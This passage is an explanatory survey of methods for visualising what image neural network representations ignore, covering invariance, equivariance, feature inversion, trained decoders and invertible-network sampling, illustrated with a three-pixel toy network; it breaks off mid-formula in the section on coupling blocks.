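# Visualising what learned representations are invariant to

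## Invariance in a learned representation, and why it is hard to see

A neural network for images turns pixel values, through a series of calculations called layers, into numbers more useful for some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or matching a face to a passport. The numbers at a given layer are the network's representation of the image. Training shapes them to carry the information the task needs, and they lose some of the other information in the image. Several kinds of method try to show what was lost, usually as pictures.

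A face recogniser such as FaceNet maps each photograph to a list of numbers, so that photographs of the same person get similar lists and photographs of different people get very different ones. It should do this whether the person looks at the camera or off to one side. Before relying on such a system, people would want to check that it ignores pose. They would also want to know what else it ignores, which is harder to find out because nobody can list the candidates in advance.

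*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme version of the goal, in which every image of a person maps to a single point and each person has a different point. Real recognisers fall short of this. On a standard set of face photographs, one version of the recogniser ArcFace put two images of the same person 0.290 apart on average, against 0.996 for images of different people. The gap is large enough to tell people apart, but the embedding still varies with something in each photograph other than identity.

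A face network's final features can still contain information about pose. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (Parde, Castillo and colleagues, 2016) fitted a simple linear classifier to the final features of two face networks, 320 numbers per image in one and 512 in the other, to predict how far each head was turned away from the camera. The predictions were within 9 degrees, though this figure is approximate because the "true" angles were themselves estimates from another program. Both networks recognised people well across poses, so good recognition doesn't prove that a network has discarded pose. However, pictures made from FaceNet in *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) suggest that its deeper layers increasingly ignore pose. Whether these findings conflict depends on what "ignore" means.

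### Invariance and equivariance

The part of a network up to a chosen layer, Φ, maps an image x to a representation z = Φ(x), the vector of activations at that layer. Each entry in z is a unit, or neuron. The network is invariant to a change in the image if the change leaves z the same, so that Φ(x′) = Φ(x), where x′ is the changed image. A single unit can be invariant in the same sense, even if the rest of z changes.

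Exact equality is usually too strict, since two representations can differ in the sixth decimal place for no interesting reason. Most work settles for approximate invariance, where the two representations lie within a tolerance ε:

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε.

The choice of ε matters. Leroy and colleagues base it on the data, counting a face recogniser as approximately invariant to a change if the change moves the representation by less than some fraction of the average distance between images of the person shown. If that fraction is one half, the ArcFace version above would have a tolerance of about 0.145 for a typical person.

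A small movement can still carry information. Suppose that turning the head shifts z only slightly, but always in the same direction. Measured by distance, the network is nearly invariant to pose, but a linear classifier can magnify the shift and recover the angle. Leroy and colleagues measured how consistent such directions are, ignoring the size of the movement. Of the eight attributes they varied in synthetic faces, head angle and age were among those with the most consistent effect in the face recognisers FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace.

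The formal name for a predictable response is equivariance. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call a representation equivariant to a transformation g if there is one fixed map M_g that works for every image:

Φ(gx) ≈ M_g Φ(x).

Invariance is the special case where M_g does nothing. The standard example of equivariance without invariance is the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position. When the image shifts, the pattern of activations shifts with it, apart from edge and sampling effects, so the network keeps the information about position. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that if Φ is invertible, some M_g always exists (by undoing Φ, transforming the image and applying Φ again), so the equation is only informative when M_g is simple, for instance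 linear.

Trained networks can be partly equivariant and partly invariant. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) scored a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, for both properties on slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled photographs. A representation that did not change at all would score about 1 on both. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth. Invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34, so even the deepest layer was far from invariant to these small changes.

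### A network with three pixels

Take an image of three pixels and a representation that adds the first two and copies the third:

Φ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂, x₃).

The image (2, 1, 5) goes to (3, 5). So does (0, 3, 5), and so does (1000, −997, 5). The set of all inputs that share one representation is the fibre of that representation:

Φ⁻¹(z) = {x : Φ(x) = z}.

For z = (3, 5), the fibre is the set of images (t, 3 − t, 5) for all real t, which form a straight line in the three-dimensional space of images. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the line widens into a narrow tube. This tube includes (2.05, 1, 5), for example, because the network maps that image to (3.05, 5). The network is also equivariant to some changes. Doubling every pixel of (2, 1, 5) gives (4, 2, 10), which the network maps to (6, 10), twice the original representation.

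Most points on the line are not natural images. Suppose that natural images in this example always satisfy x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, meaning that brightness is never negative and the first pixel is at least as bright as the second. Then 3 − t ≥ 0 gives t ≤ 3, and t ≥ 3 − t gives t ≥ 1.5. The remaining points form the natural fibre, the segment from (1.5, 1.5, 5) to (3, 0, 5).

It is easy to confuse these two sets. The natural fibre contains the variation among real photographs that the network ignores. The whole fibre contains everything the network cannot tell apart, including images that no camera would produce. Someone who looked at ten samples from the segment would conclude that the network has a mild and fairly sensible tolerance for moving brightness between two neighbouring pixels. If they then saw (1000, −997, 5), they would conclude that the network is broken, although its formula has not changed.

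Rombach and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to images that are likely under the training data, which rules out unnatural ones. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead start from white noise, so as not to favour any class of object. They adjust the noise until its activations at a chosen layer match those of a natural input, and call the resulting synthetic input a model metamer. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader needs to know which one produced a picture to interpret it.

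Natural-looking images can also cause problems. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two ways a network can fail. The more familiar failure is being too sensitive, as with adversarial examples, where a change usually too small for a person to notice alters the network's answer. A network can also be too invariant, so that its activations stay the same even when the image changes so much that a person would name a different object. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small misleading changes so that it learns to resist them, targets the first failure but does not directly penalise a fibre for being too large.

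### What later layers cannot undo

In a feedforward network, each layer takes its input only from the layer before, so if two images have the same representation at one layer, they have the same representation at every later layer. If Φ(x) = Φ(x′) and h is all the layers after Φ, then h(Φ(x)) = h(Φ(x′)).

If the next layer of the three-pixel network adds its two inputs, it sends the image (2, 1, 5) to 8, along with the rest of its line. But (8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 8) also go to 8, and the fibre grows from a line to the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 8. Further layers can enlarge a fibre or leave it unchanged, but they can never shrink it.

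Real networks can merge different inputs in several places. Jacobsen and colleagues name subsampling, which throws some values away, and the ReLU, a very common step that replaces every negative number with zero, so that −1 and −4 both become 0. How much a network loses in practice has to be measured. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied nine convolutional networks trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to rebuild small patches of the layer's input from its output. In seven of the nine networks, among layers whose filters span more than one pixel, the share of variance recovered fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end.

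Depth predicted the loss well in networks that repeat one type of layer, such as VGG16, but only weakly in networks that alternate several types, such as ResNet50. How much a layer has to compress its input predicted the loss more consistently. Layers with enough output channels to hold the variation in their input lost almost nothing, wherever they were in the network. The figures are lower bounds on the information a layer keeps, since a stronger decoder often recovers more.

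The rule that merged inputs stay merged holds for exact equality, but later layers can enlarge a small difference. The images (2, 1, 5) and (2.05, 1, 5) differ by 0.05 in the representation. If the next layer multiplies the first entry by 100, the difference becomes 5. A method that matches a layer loosely can therefore produce an image whose representations in later layers are quite different from the original's.

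The other qualification is that a deep layer may have discarded less than its position suggests, because skip connections carry values around a block of layers and add them back afterwards. If x₁ bypasses the first layer and rejoins the network later, the later layers can distinguish (2, 1, 5) from (1, 2, 5) after all. Feather and colleagues therefore match activations only at stages where all the branches have rejoined. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a paper on turning images into discrete tokens, argues that skip connections carry enough low-level detail through modern image encoders for a lightweight decoder to rebuild the picture.

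### Testing a list of transformations

The obvious way to find invariances is to rotate, shift or tint an image and compare the representations before and after. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) defines invariance relative to a finite set of such transformations, for instance rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests vision-language models under rotation, rescaling and no change. Such tests are easy to run and give a clear answer for each transformation, but the tester has to name the property in advance, a problem Lin and colleagues note in earlier methods.

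Here is the same test on the three-pixel network, starting from (2, 1, 5) with its representation (3, 5):

| Change | New image | New representation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift every pixel one place, wrapping round | (5, 2, 1) | (7, 1) |
| Mirror | (5, 1, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Add 1 to every pixel | (3, 2, 6) | (5, 6) |
| Double every pixel | (4, 2, 10) | (6, 10) |

The network has a whole line of invariances, because moving brightness from the second pixel to the first leaves the representation unchanged. The tester didn't try that change. All four changes the tester did try alter the representation, so the tester would reasonably report that the network isn't invariant to anything.

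*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) traces sets of images that drive a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex equally strongly. One set was a loop through the colour wheel, with the object's shape roughly constant, which a tester might well have thought to try. Many of the others were hard to describe in simple words. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for image changes that leave the response of a unit in an artificial network unchanged. The images they found were farther from the original in pixel terms than those produced by affine transformations (such as shifts, rotations and rescalings), yet preserved the response better, so testing only a standard list of transformations would have understated what the unit tolerates.

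The right list would differ between networks anyway. Besides convolutional networks, the main architecture is the vision transformer, which *Back to the Feature* (2026) describes as processing an image as a sequence of fixed-size patches. Training methods vary more than architectures do. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) describes two versions of self-supervised training, which uses no human labels. The DINO family trains one network to match another's output on different crops of the same picture, while MAE hides a large fraction of the patches and trains the network to fill them in. CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web images by aligning each image's representation with that of its text. One would expect DINO to encourage a network to ignore a crop's position, and MAE to penalise the loss of fine detail.

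Yeasmin and colleagues then tested whether information about an object's pose survives in 31 such pretrained networks, by comparing each image with 162 rendered views of the object at known rotations. It survived broadly but unevenly. Pose information was strongest in the middle layers when the images were clean renders. On real photographs, a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters beat a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion, so a network's size is a poor guide to what it keeps.

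### Three families of method

The methods that don't need a list fall into three families. One searches for images whose representation matches a target z. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until Φ(x) is close to z. On the three-pixel network, the search could stop at (4, −1, 5) or anywhere else on the line, depending on where it began. To get something that looks more like a photograph, the paper adds an image prior, which is any assumption about what images look like. Its prior penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbours. The rule x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 is also an image prior. Any prior adds something to the picture that z did not contain.

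A second family samples images from a generator, a network that has learned from data to produce plausible pictures. Rombach and colleagues build theirs on an autoencoder, in which one network encodes the image as a code and another rebuilds the image from it. Other methods use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a picture over many small steps. The prior is now far stronger, which makes the results look good, but the main worry is that it may also supply details that z does not fix. A reconstructed face may have a beard because z fixes it, or because many faces in the training data have one. The same worry comes up in neuroscience, where *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity* (2026) reconstructs films from recordings of the visual cortex and cautions that the pretrained video model can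 add texture and object detail that the recordings only weakly specify.

The re-encoding check catches some of this. It passes the generated image x̂ back through the network and measures ‖Φ(x̂) − z‖. Suppose a generator receives z = (3, 5) and returns (2, 1.5, 5). Re-encoding gives (3.5, 5), a miss of 0.5. The image (2.4, 0.6, 5) passes, but so does (1000, −997, 5), because the check tests only whether an image lies on the fibre, not whether it looks natural. The check also doesn't measure coverage, so a generator that returned (2, 1, 5) every time would get a perfect score and reveal no invariance. Feather and colleagues require a match much closer than the one between randomly chosen pairs of natural inputs, which seems a sensible minimum.

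The third family calculates the ignored directions from the network itself. For a small change v to the pixels,

Φ(x + v) ≈ Φ(x) + Jv,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of each unit with respect to each pixel. The network ignores v, at least to a first approximation, if Jv = 0. In the three-pixel network J has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so v₁ + v₂ = 0 and v₃ = 0, and the only ignored direction is (1, −1, 0) or a multiple of it. Because this Φ is linear, following that direction from (2, 1, 5) traces out the entire fibre. In a real network the fibre generally curves, and the answer is reliable only near the starting image. Nor does the calculation take any account of what is natural. One step along (1, −1, 0) leads from (2, 1, 5) to (3, 0, 5), the end of the natural segment, and the next leads to (4, −1, 5), which is no longer an image anyone could photograph.

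## Reconstructing a single image from a representation

One way to see what a representation keeps is to rebuild an image from it, which is called feature inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi take a photograph x₀, compute its representation Φ₀ = Φ(x₀), and search for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x).

The first term is the mismatch between the two representations, scaled to a similar size at every layer. The other two are regularisers, penalties that together make up the image prior. Each λ sets the weight of its penalty.

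R₁ keeps pixel values within a sensible range. It raises each pixel's distance from the average to the sixth power and adds up the results, so a pixel twice as far from the average costs 64 times as much. R₂ is the total variation, which compares neighbouring pixels:

R₂(x) = Σ (a² + b²)^(β/2),

where a and b are the differences between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. With β = 1, isolated spikes appeared in the pictures from layers that subsample. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes, because one jump of 10 then costs 100 while ten steps of 1 cost only 10. For the same reason, it also washed out real edges.

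The search starts from random noise and changes only the image's pixels, leaving the network's weights fixed. At each step the network computes the current image's representation, and backpropagation (the calculation also used to train networks) gives the direction in which to change each pixel. The search adds this change to 90% of the previous step, a technique called momentum that speeds up the descent. After a few hundred steps the step size drops tenfold, and the search continues until the total stops falling.

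In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi ran this on a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, whose units each receive input from the whole image. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost identical to the photograph. Those from the later convolutional layers were still faithful but increasingly fuzzy. The fully connected layers produced collages of parts similar but not identical to the original's. When they repeated the search on a photograph of a flamingo, the deepest layers produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and scales. Repeating the search exposes invariance because the resulting pictures all have nearly the same representation in the network.

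Some of the growing fuzziness comes from the reconstruction method rather than the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weight on total variation partly by eye, and made it 100 times larger for the deepest layers than for the earliest ones. The reconstructions also matched their target representations fairly loosely. They measured the mismatch as a share of the average distance between the representations of different photographs, and it ranged from 8.5% at the last layer to 25.7% at the fifth convolutional layer. With the smallest weight, the mismatch at the last layer fell to 5.3%, but the pictures barely resembled natural images.

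### How the regulariser chooses the picture

For the three-pixel network, Φ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂, x₃), the fibre of the target (3, 5) is the line (t, 3 − t, 5). Without the regularisers, the mismatch depends on the first two pixels only through their sum, so every step of the search changes both by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. A search that starts at (0, 0, 0) ends at (1.5, 1.5, 5), and one that starts at (4, −1, 0) ends at (4, −1, 5). Repeated runs from random noise would end at different points on the line, which would reveal the invariance.

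Now add a regulariser that prefers the smallest norm, with a weight so small that the match stays practically exact. On the fibre, the squared norm is

t² + (3 − t)² + 25.

Its derivative is 4t − 6, so the minimum is at t = 1.5. The search now returns (1.5, 1.5, 5) wherever it starts and whether the original image was (2, 1, 5), (3, 0, 5) or (1000, −997, 5). The representation fixes only the third pixel and the sum of the other two, and the regulariser splits that sum evenly. A reader who saw ten identical pictures from ten runs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the representation fixes every pixel.

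A different regulariser gives a different point. Penalising the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, as total variation does with β = 2, gives (2t − 3)² + (t + 2)², which is smallest at t = 0.8. The resulting picture, (0.8, 2.2, 5), matches the target just as well but isn't on the natural fibre, because the first pixel is darker than the second. A heavier weight moves the picture off the fibre entirely. With a weight of 0.1 on the squared norm, and the mismatch left unscaled, the search ends near (1.43, 1.43, 4.55), whose representation is (2.86, 4.55).

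In a deep network, the search can end at many different images even with a regulariser, which is why Mahendran and Vedaldi's runs differed. The differences between runs still show only part of the fibre. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, makes the general point that a whole class of images matches a given representation, and that the starting point, regulariser and search path determine which one is found.

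Shu's alternative avoids the search. It runs the original photograph through the network and traces a chosen feature back towards the pixels, using the derivatives at that photograph. These derivatives measure how sensitive the feature is to each earlier value, so Shu fits linear corrections on a set of calibration images to convert the sensitivities into estimates of the values themselves. After that, a single backward pass produces a picture, in vision transformers as well as convolutional networks.

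However, the derivatives from the original photograph also shape the picture, and substituting those from another photograph changes it. The method therefore shows what a feature picked out of one particular image, but can't show which other images share a representation. The pictures can also differ greatly from the input. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) used a similar calibrated backward pass to produce pictures from a vision transformer. On 185 photographs of pets, their correlation with the originals was 0.217, which is weak but well above the 0.009 obtained with untrained corrections.

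### An untrained network as the prior

Total variation is a crude description of a photograph. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, replaced it with a convolutional network g that generates the image. The input n to this generator is fixed random noise, its weights θ start at random values, and the search adjusts the weights instead of the pixels:

minimise over θ: ‖Φ(g_θ(n)) − Φ₀‖².

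Surprisingly, the generator helps even though it has not been trained on any photographs. With about two million weights, it can reproduce almost any image, including noise, so its usefulness depends on how quickly it fits different images. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted it to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the first two targets than for the other two. A convolutional generator applies the same filters everywhere, which probably makes images with repeated local structure easy to fit. Since it can eventually fit noise too, stopping the search early is part of the prior.

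On AlexNet, this method gave much clearer pictures than total variation, especially from the first two fully connected layers, where total variation still produced noisy images. The generator was not trained on images, so it cannot have added a typical dog or sky learned from a training set. Its structure still favours some points on the fibre over others, and a later section compares the images that different priors produce for the same target.

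### Many representations, one image

A fibre contains all the images that share one representation. Conversely, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) asked in *Readout Representation* how many different representations lead back to the same image. For each of 64 photographs from ImageNet, they computed the representation, added random noise to it at ten different levels, inverted each noisy version with the deep image prior and compared the result with the original photograph.

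They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the original and noisy representations. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the original representation. Even so, reconstructions from the early layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, had a pixel correlation above 0.9 with the original photograph.

The "representation size" of an image at a layer is the largest correlation distance at which the image can still be recovered to that standard. In VGG19 it averaged 0.81 at the first convolutional layer, 0.73 at the start of the third block of layers, 0.40 at the start of the fourth and 0.11 at the start of the fifth. The early and middle layers of the vision transformer DINOv2 also tolerated heavy noise. In CLIP, only the early layers did, and many of the inversions collapsed into a single flat colour.

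Redundancy makes this possible. Suppose a network copies one pixel into four units, so that a pixel of 4 becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Noise might turn this into (3, 6, 4, 3), which doesn't represent any pixel value. The closest vector that does is (4, 4, 4, 4), because the noisy numbers still average 4, so inversion recovers the original pixel. VGG19's first layer has 64 channels for an image with three, which leaves plenty of room for such averaging.

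Redundancy and invariance are separate properties, though. If a network copied the sum x₁ + x₂ into four units, the sum would survive noise just as well, but the copies still couldn't distinguish (2, 1) from (3, 0). A small representation size can mean either that noise easily destroys the information or that even the clean representation isn't enough to recover the image.

The deep image prior accounts for some of the effect, since it removes noise by itself. Onoo and colleagues tested this by adding noise directly to the pixels and fitting the generator to the result, which gave a representation size of 0.32. That is well below the sizes for the early layers of VGG19, so the prior can't explain all of those layers' tolerance. They also found a size of zero at every layer for images of pure noise, and took this as a sign that representation size depends on the kind of image. But a generator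 that tends not to produce noise would have difficulty recovering these images from any network, so the prior could account for much of this result.

### Decoders trained on photographs

These searches have to be run again for every image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder network to do the inversion in one pass. They ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet with its weights fixed, and trained a separate decoder for each layer to predict the photograph from that layer's activations. Their decoders took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported for pixel optimisation.

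The training loss was the squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones, and this determines what the pictures show. Consider all the natural images x with a given representation z. The decoder receives only z, so it has to output the same image c for all of them. Let m be their average, weighted by how common each image is. For any one of them,

‖x − c‖² = ‖x − m‖² + 2(x − m)·(m − c) + ‖m − c‖².

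Averaged over all the images, x − m is zero, so the middle term disappears. The expected error is therefore

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖².

The decoder can't affect the first part, and the second part is smallest when c = m. The best possible decoder therefore returns the average of the natural images that share the representation, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

In the three-pixel example, the natural fibre runs from t = 1.5 to t = 3. If every t in that range is equally common, the average is 2.25 and the decoder returns (2.25, 0.75, 5). The smallest-norm search returns (1.5, 1.5, 5) instead, although both match the target exactly. The decoder's remaining error is 0.1875 in each of the first two pixels and zero in the third, so the errors show where natural images vary without changing z. In a photograph, these errors appear as blur. If a representation captures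 that a bird is present but not which way it faces, the average blends left-facing and right-facing birds.

The average of images with the same representation can have a different representation. For example, a network that computes |x| gives 1 and −1 the same representation, but gives their average, 0, a different one. A blurred reconstruction can therefore fail the re-encoding check even when the decoder outputs the average exactly.

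A sharp detail in a reconstruction does not prove that the representation contains it. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale images, so the features held no colour information. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because their colours are predictable. They left some people grey and occasionally produced the wrong colour.

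The decoders reconstructed pictures close to the originals from AlexNet's convolutional layers, though deeper layers gave less fine detail. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even the final layer, with 1,000 numbers (one per ImageNet category), gave blurry pictures with the right colours and roughly the right positions. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed a red apple to green or blue, the colour in the reconstruction changed too. Most of this information was in the small activations for categories the network did not predict, and the five largest activations contributed little.

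Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the same deep layers were sharper than the decoder's but had lost the colours and positions. Taken alone, the two sets of pictures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether AlexNet's last layers ignore colour. Pixel optimisation accepts any image with a close enough representation, including one with the wrong colours. The decoder returns the average of the photographs that produce a given set of activations, so if most of them show a red apple, the average is red. The loose matching may also have contributed to the loss of colour, because a search can get the large activations right while missing the small ones that carry colour.

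Dosovitskiy and Brox estimated how much of the information loss came from training AlexNet to classify, rather than from representing an image with fewer numbers. They trained autoencoders with the same architecture, so AlexNet's weights were also optimised for reconstruction. Reconstruction error fell substantially for the deeper layers, and images could be recovered almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Those layers therefore had the capacity to encode most of the image, but classification training had not used it.

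*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the blur in reconstructed images to averaging over plausible images, and adds two losses to counter it. One compares images by their features in a network. The other, called an adversarial loss, penalises images that a second network can tell apart from photographs. The results are sharper because the decoder produces one plausible image instead of an average, but they no longer show where the representation allows the image to vary.

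### Decoding newer encoders

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) used trained decoders to compare two encoders with the same architecture, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Both learned to match images with their captions, as CLIP does. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, produce consistent features for different views of an image, and fill in hidden patches. If these extra tasks depend on visual detail, SigLIP2 should keep more of it.

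They kept each encoder fixed and trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection. The decoder had four transformer blocks and a series of upsampling layers, and the loss was again squared pixel error. They used four image resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels on a side, and held back 4,000 photographs for validation. To score a reconstruction, they passed it and the original through a judge network and took the cosine similarity between the two outputs, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The judges were CLIP and SigLIP2.

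Reconstructions from SigLIP2 scored higher at all four resolutions with both judges. Allakhverdov and colleagues tested the difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences, and a bootstrap, which resamples the images 100,000 times. The difference was least significant at 384 pixels with SigLIP2 as judge, where the p-values were 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. In every other comparison the Wilcoxon p-value was below 10⁻⁶³.

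With so many images, though, even a small difference produces a tiny p-value, so these figures are good evidence that SigLIP2 scores higher but little evidence of how much higher. SigLIP2 could also be biased when used to score its own reconstructions, so the matching result from CLIP is more useful. The two models also differ in more than the extra tasks, because SigLIP was trained on English captions and SigLIP2 on many languages.

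Higher resolution also gave better reconstructions, although at every resolution the encoders produce as many numbers as the image has pixel values. A 224 × 224-pixel image, for example, gives 14 × 14 patches with 768 numbers each, or 150,528 in total. That is enough to store the whole image, and training determines what the encoders store. The study also uses the same decoders to edit colours by changing the features, which a later section covers.

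Most recent work on decoders has a practical purpose. Image generators usually work on a compressed code rather than on pixels, often one produced by SD-VAE, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct images. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced SD-VAE's encoder with a fixed, pretrained one such as DINOv2 and trained only a decoder. Many had assumed that such encoders discard too much information for a decoder to reconstruct the image well. For example, DINOv2's training randomly alters image colours, which should teach it to ignore colour.

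The decoders did very well on the measure that Zheng and colleagues used, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of two collections of images, here the originals and the reconstructions, and lower is better. It doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference that does, gives a different ranking in *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026), with lower again being better:

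| Encoder | FID (Zheng and colleagues) | LPIPS (*Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?*) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 0.255 |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 0.14 |

MAE does best on both FID and LPIPS, as one might expect of an encoder trained to fill in missing patches. DINOv2 beats SD-VAE on FID but does clearly worse on LPIPS, so its reconstructions look more like real photographs but differ more from the input images.

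Pixel accuracy shows the same gap. *HiRAE* (2026) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 18.80 decibels for the DINOv2 decoder and 26.90 for SD-VAE. Ten decibels is a factor of ten in squared error, so DINOv2's squared error is about 6.5 times as large. A typical pixel is off by about 11% of the full brightness range, compared with 4.5% for SD-VAE.

Adversarial losses explain only some of this. If a decoder returned a random member of the natural fibre instead of the average, its expected squared error would double (from 0.375 to 0.75 in the three-pixel example), which would lower PSNR by 3 decibels. The gap here is 8, and decoders like SD-VAE's normally train with an adversarial loss too. A weak decoder doesn't explain the rest. *DINO-Tok* (2025) more than doubled the size of a decoder for DINO's last-layer features, from 125 million parameters to 268 million, and PSNR rose only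 from 19.44 to 19.56. When the smaller decoder also received features from earlier layers, PSNR reached 25.07, so the missing detail was in the network but had not reached the last layer in a usable form.

*Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) measured this loss across all 24 layers of a DINOv3 model. PSNR fell from 40.95 at the first layer to 28.09 at the last, while the accuracy of a linear classifier on the same features rose from 6.5% to 83.6%. The PSNR values are high because each decoder only had to reconstruct a few images from its own training set, so the trend is more informative than the absolute values.

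Engineers now combine layers to get better pictures. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) adds up the last several layers, and *HiRAE* learns how to combine all of them, which raised PSNR from 22.7 to 26.4 with the same DINOv3 encoder. These sharper pictures are misleading about what the last layer ignores, because the extra detail comes from earlier layers.

Decoders also learn what is typical of their training images. Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, warn that the DINOv2 decoder can distort the colours of images unlike those it was trained on. We would expect this if the decoder gets some colours from the features and fills in others based on what is usual in photographs.

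### Patch grids and single vectors

These decoders all receive the whole grid of patch features, which for a standard DINOv2 encoder is 256 vectors of 768 numbers each. Many applications instead use a single vector of the same length, such as the CLS token, an extra vector that a vision transformer uses to summarise the image.

Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation*, point out that unCLIP image generators can work from a single CLIP vector, but produce variations on the original image. They suggest this is because CLIP learns to match images with descriptions, which doesn't require it to keep exact positions. But misplaced objects in a picture made from a single vector wouldn't by themselves prove that the vector had lost their positions. Pixel optimisation made AlexNet's last layer seem to have lost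 position, but a trained decoder recovered some of that information.

Reconstructions are more accurate when the decoder has more vectors to work from. *Bifrost-1* (2025) rebuilt images from different numbers of CLIP patch features, and the full grid of 256 gave more accurate results than smaller grids. The kind of vector also matters. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have versions with four "register" tokens, which aren't tied to any place in the image. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, found that a decoder given only these four tokens recovered some colour and texture but lost most objects and the layout. When they added the registers to DINOv2's full patch grid, PSNR rose slightly, from 19.49 to 19.73.

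The patches may still have contained the information despite that improvement, because a decoder recovers only what it has learned to extract. Drexlin and colleagues suggest that the registers may simply make colour easier to use. When they kept an image's patches fixed and swapped in registers from a recoloured version, the colours of the reconstruction shifted towards the new ones.

A single vector can hold much more than the CLS token normally does. Gui and colleagues found that the CLS token of a fixed encoder gave poor reconstructions. They then trained the token's starting value, the vector that enters the first layer, together with a generative decoder, without changing the rest of the encoder. The reconstructions became close to the originals, with an FID of 1.85. The encoder's layers already carried the necessary detail, and changing the starting value was enough to bring that detail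 into the CLS token.

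## Sampling the ignored variation with an invertible network

A decoder trained on squared error produces one picture for each representation, an average of all the photographs that share it. A random sample of those photographs would better show what the network ignores. The 2020 method of Rombach and colleagues generates such a sample by learning from data how images with the same representation differ.

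The network under study, Φ, stays fixed. An autoencoder works alongside it. Its encoder E compresses an image x into a short code z̄ = E(x), and its decoder D rebuilds the image from the code. Because the autoencoder learns only to reconstruct, the code should keep details that Φ discards. The last component is an invertible neural network (INN), whose output always determines its input exactly, by a formula that is easy to compute. This INN, τ, is conditional, which means that it receives the representation z = Φ(x) along with the code. It returns a vector of the same length as the code:

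v = τ(z̄ | z).

Training pushes v towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every entry varies independently with mean 0 and variance 1. This target is the same for every z, so v should be independent of z. But z and v together determine z̄, so v must contain the information in the code z̄ that is missing from the representation z.

To visualise a representation z, one draws v at random, runs τ backwards to get z̄ = τ⁻¹(v | z), and decodes z̄ with D. Each new v gives another picture. If the method works, features that stay the same across the pictures come from z, and Φ has discarded those that change.

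The same autoencoder works for every layer and every network studied on the same kind of images, so only τ needs retraining. The companion paper *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) reports that retraining usually takes less than a day on a single graphics card.

### Running a network backwards

An ordinary layer can merge different inputs, and then no formula can recover them. The INN instead uses coupling blocks, a design from *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016). A block splits the code into two halves, u and w, and changes one half at a time:

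u′ = u · s₁(w, h) + b₁(w, h)

w′ = w · s₂(u′, h) + b₂(u′, h)

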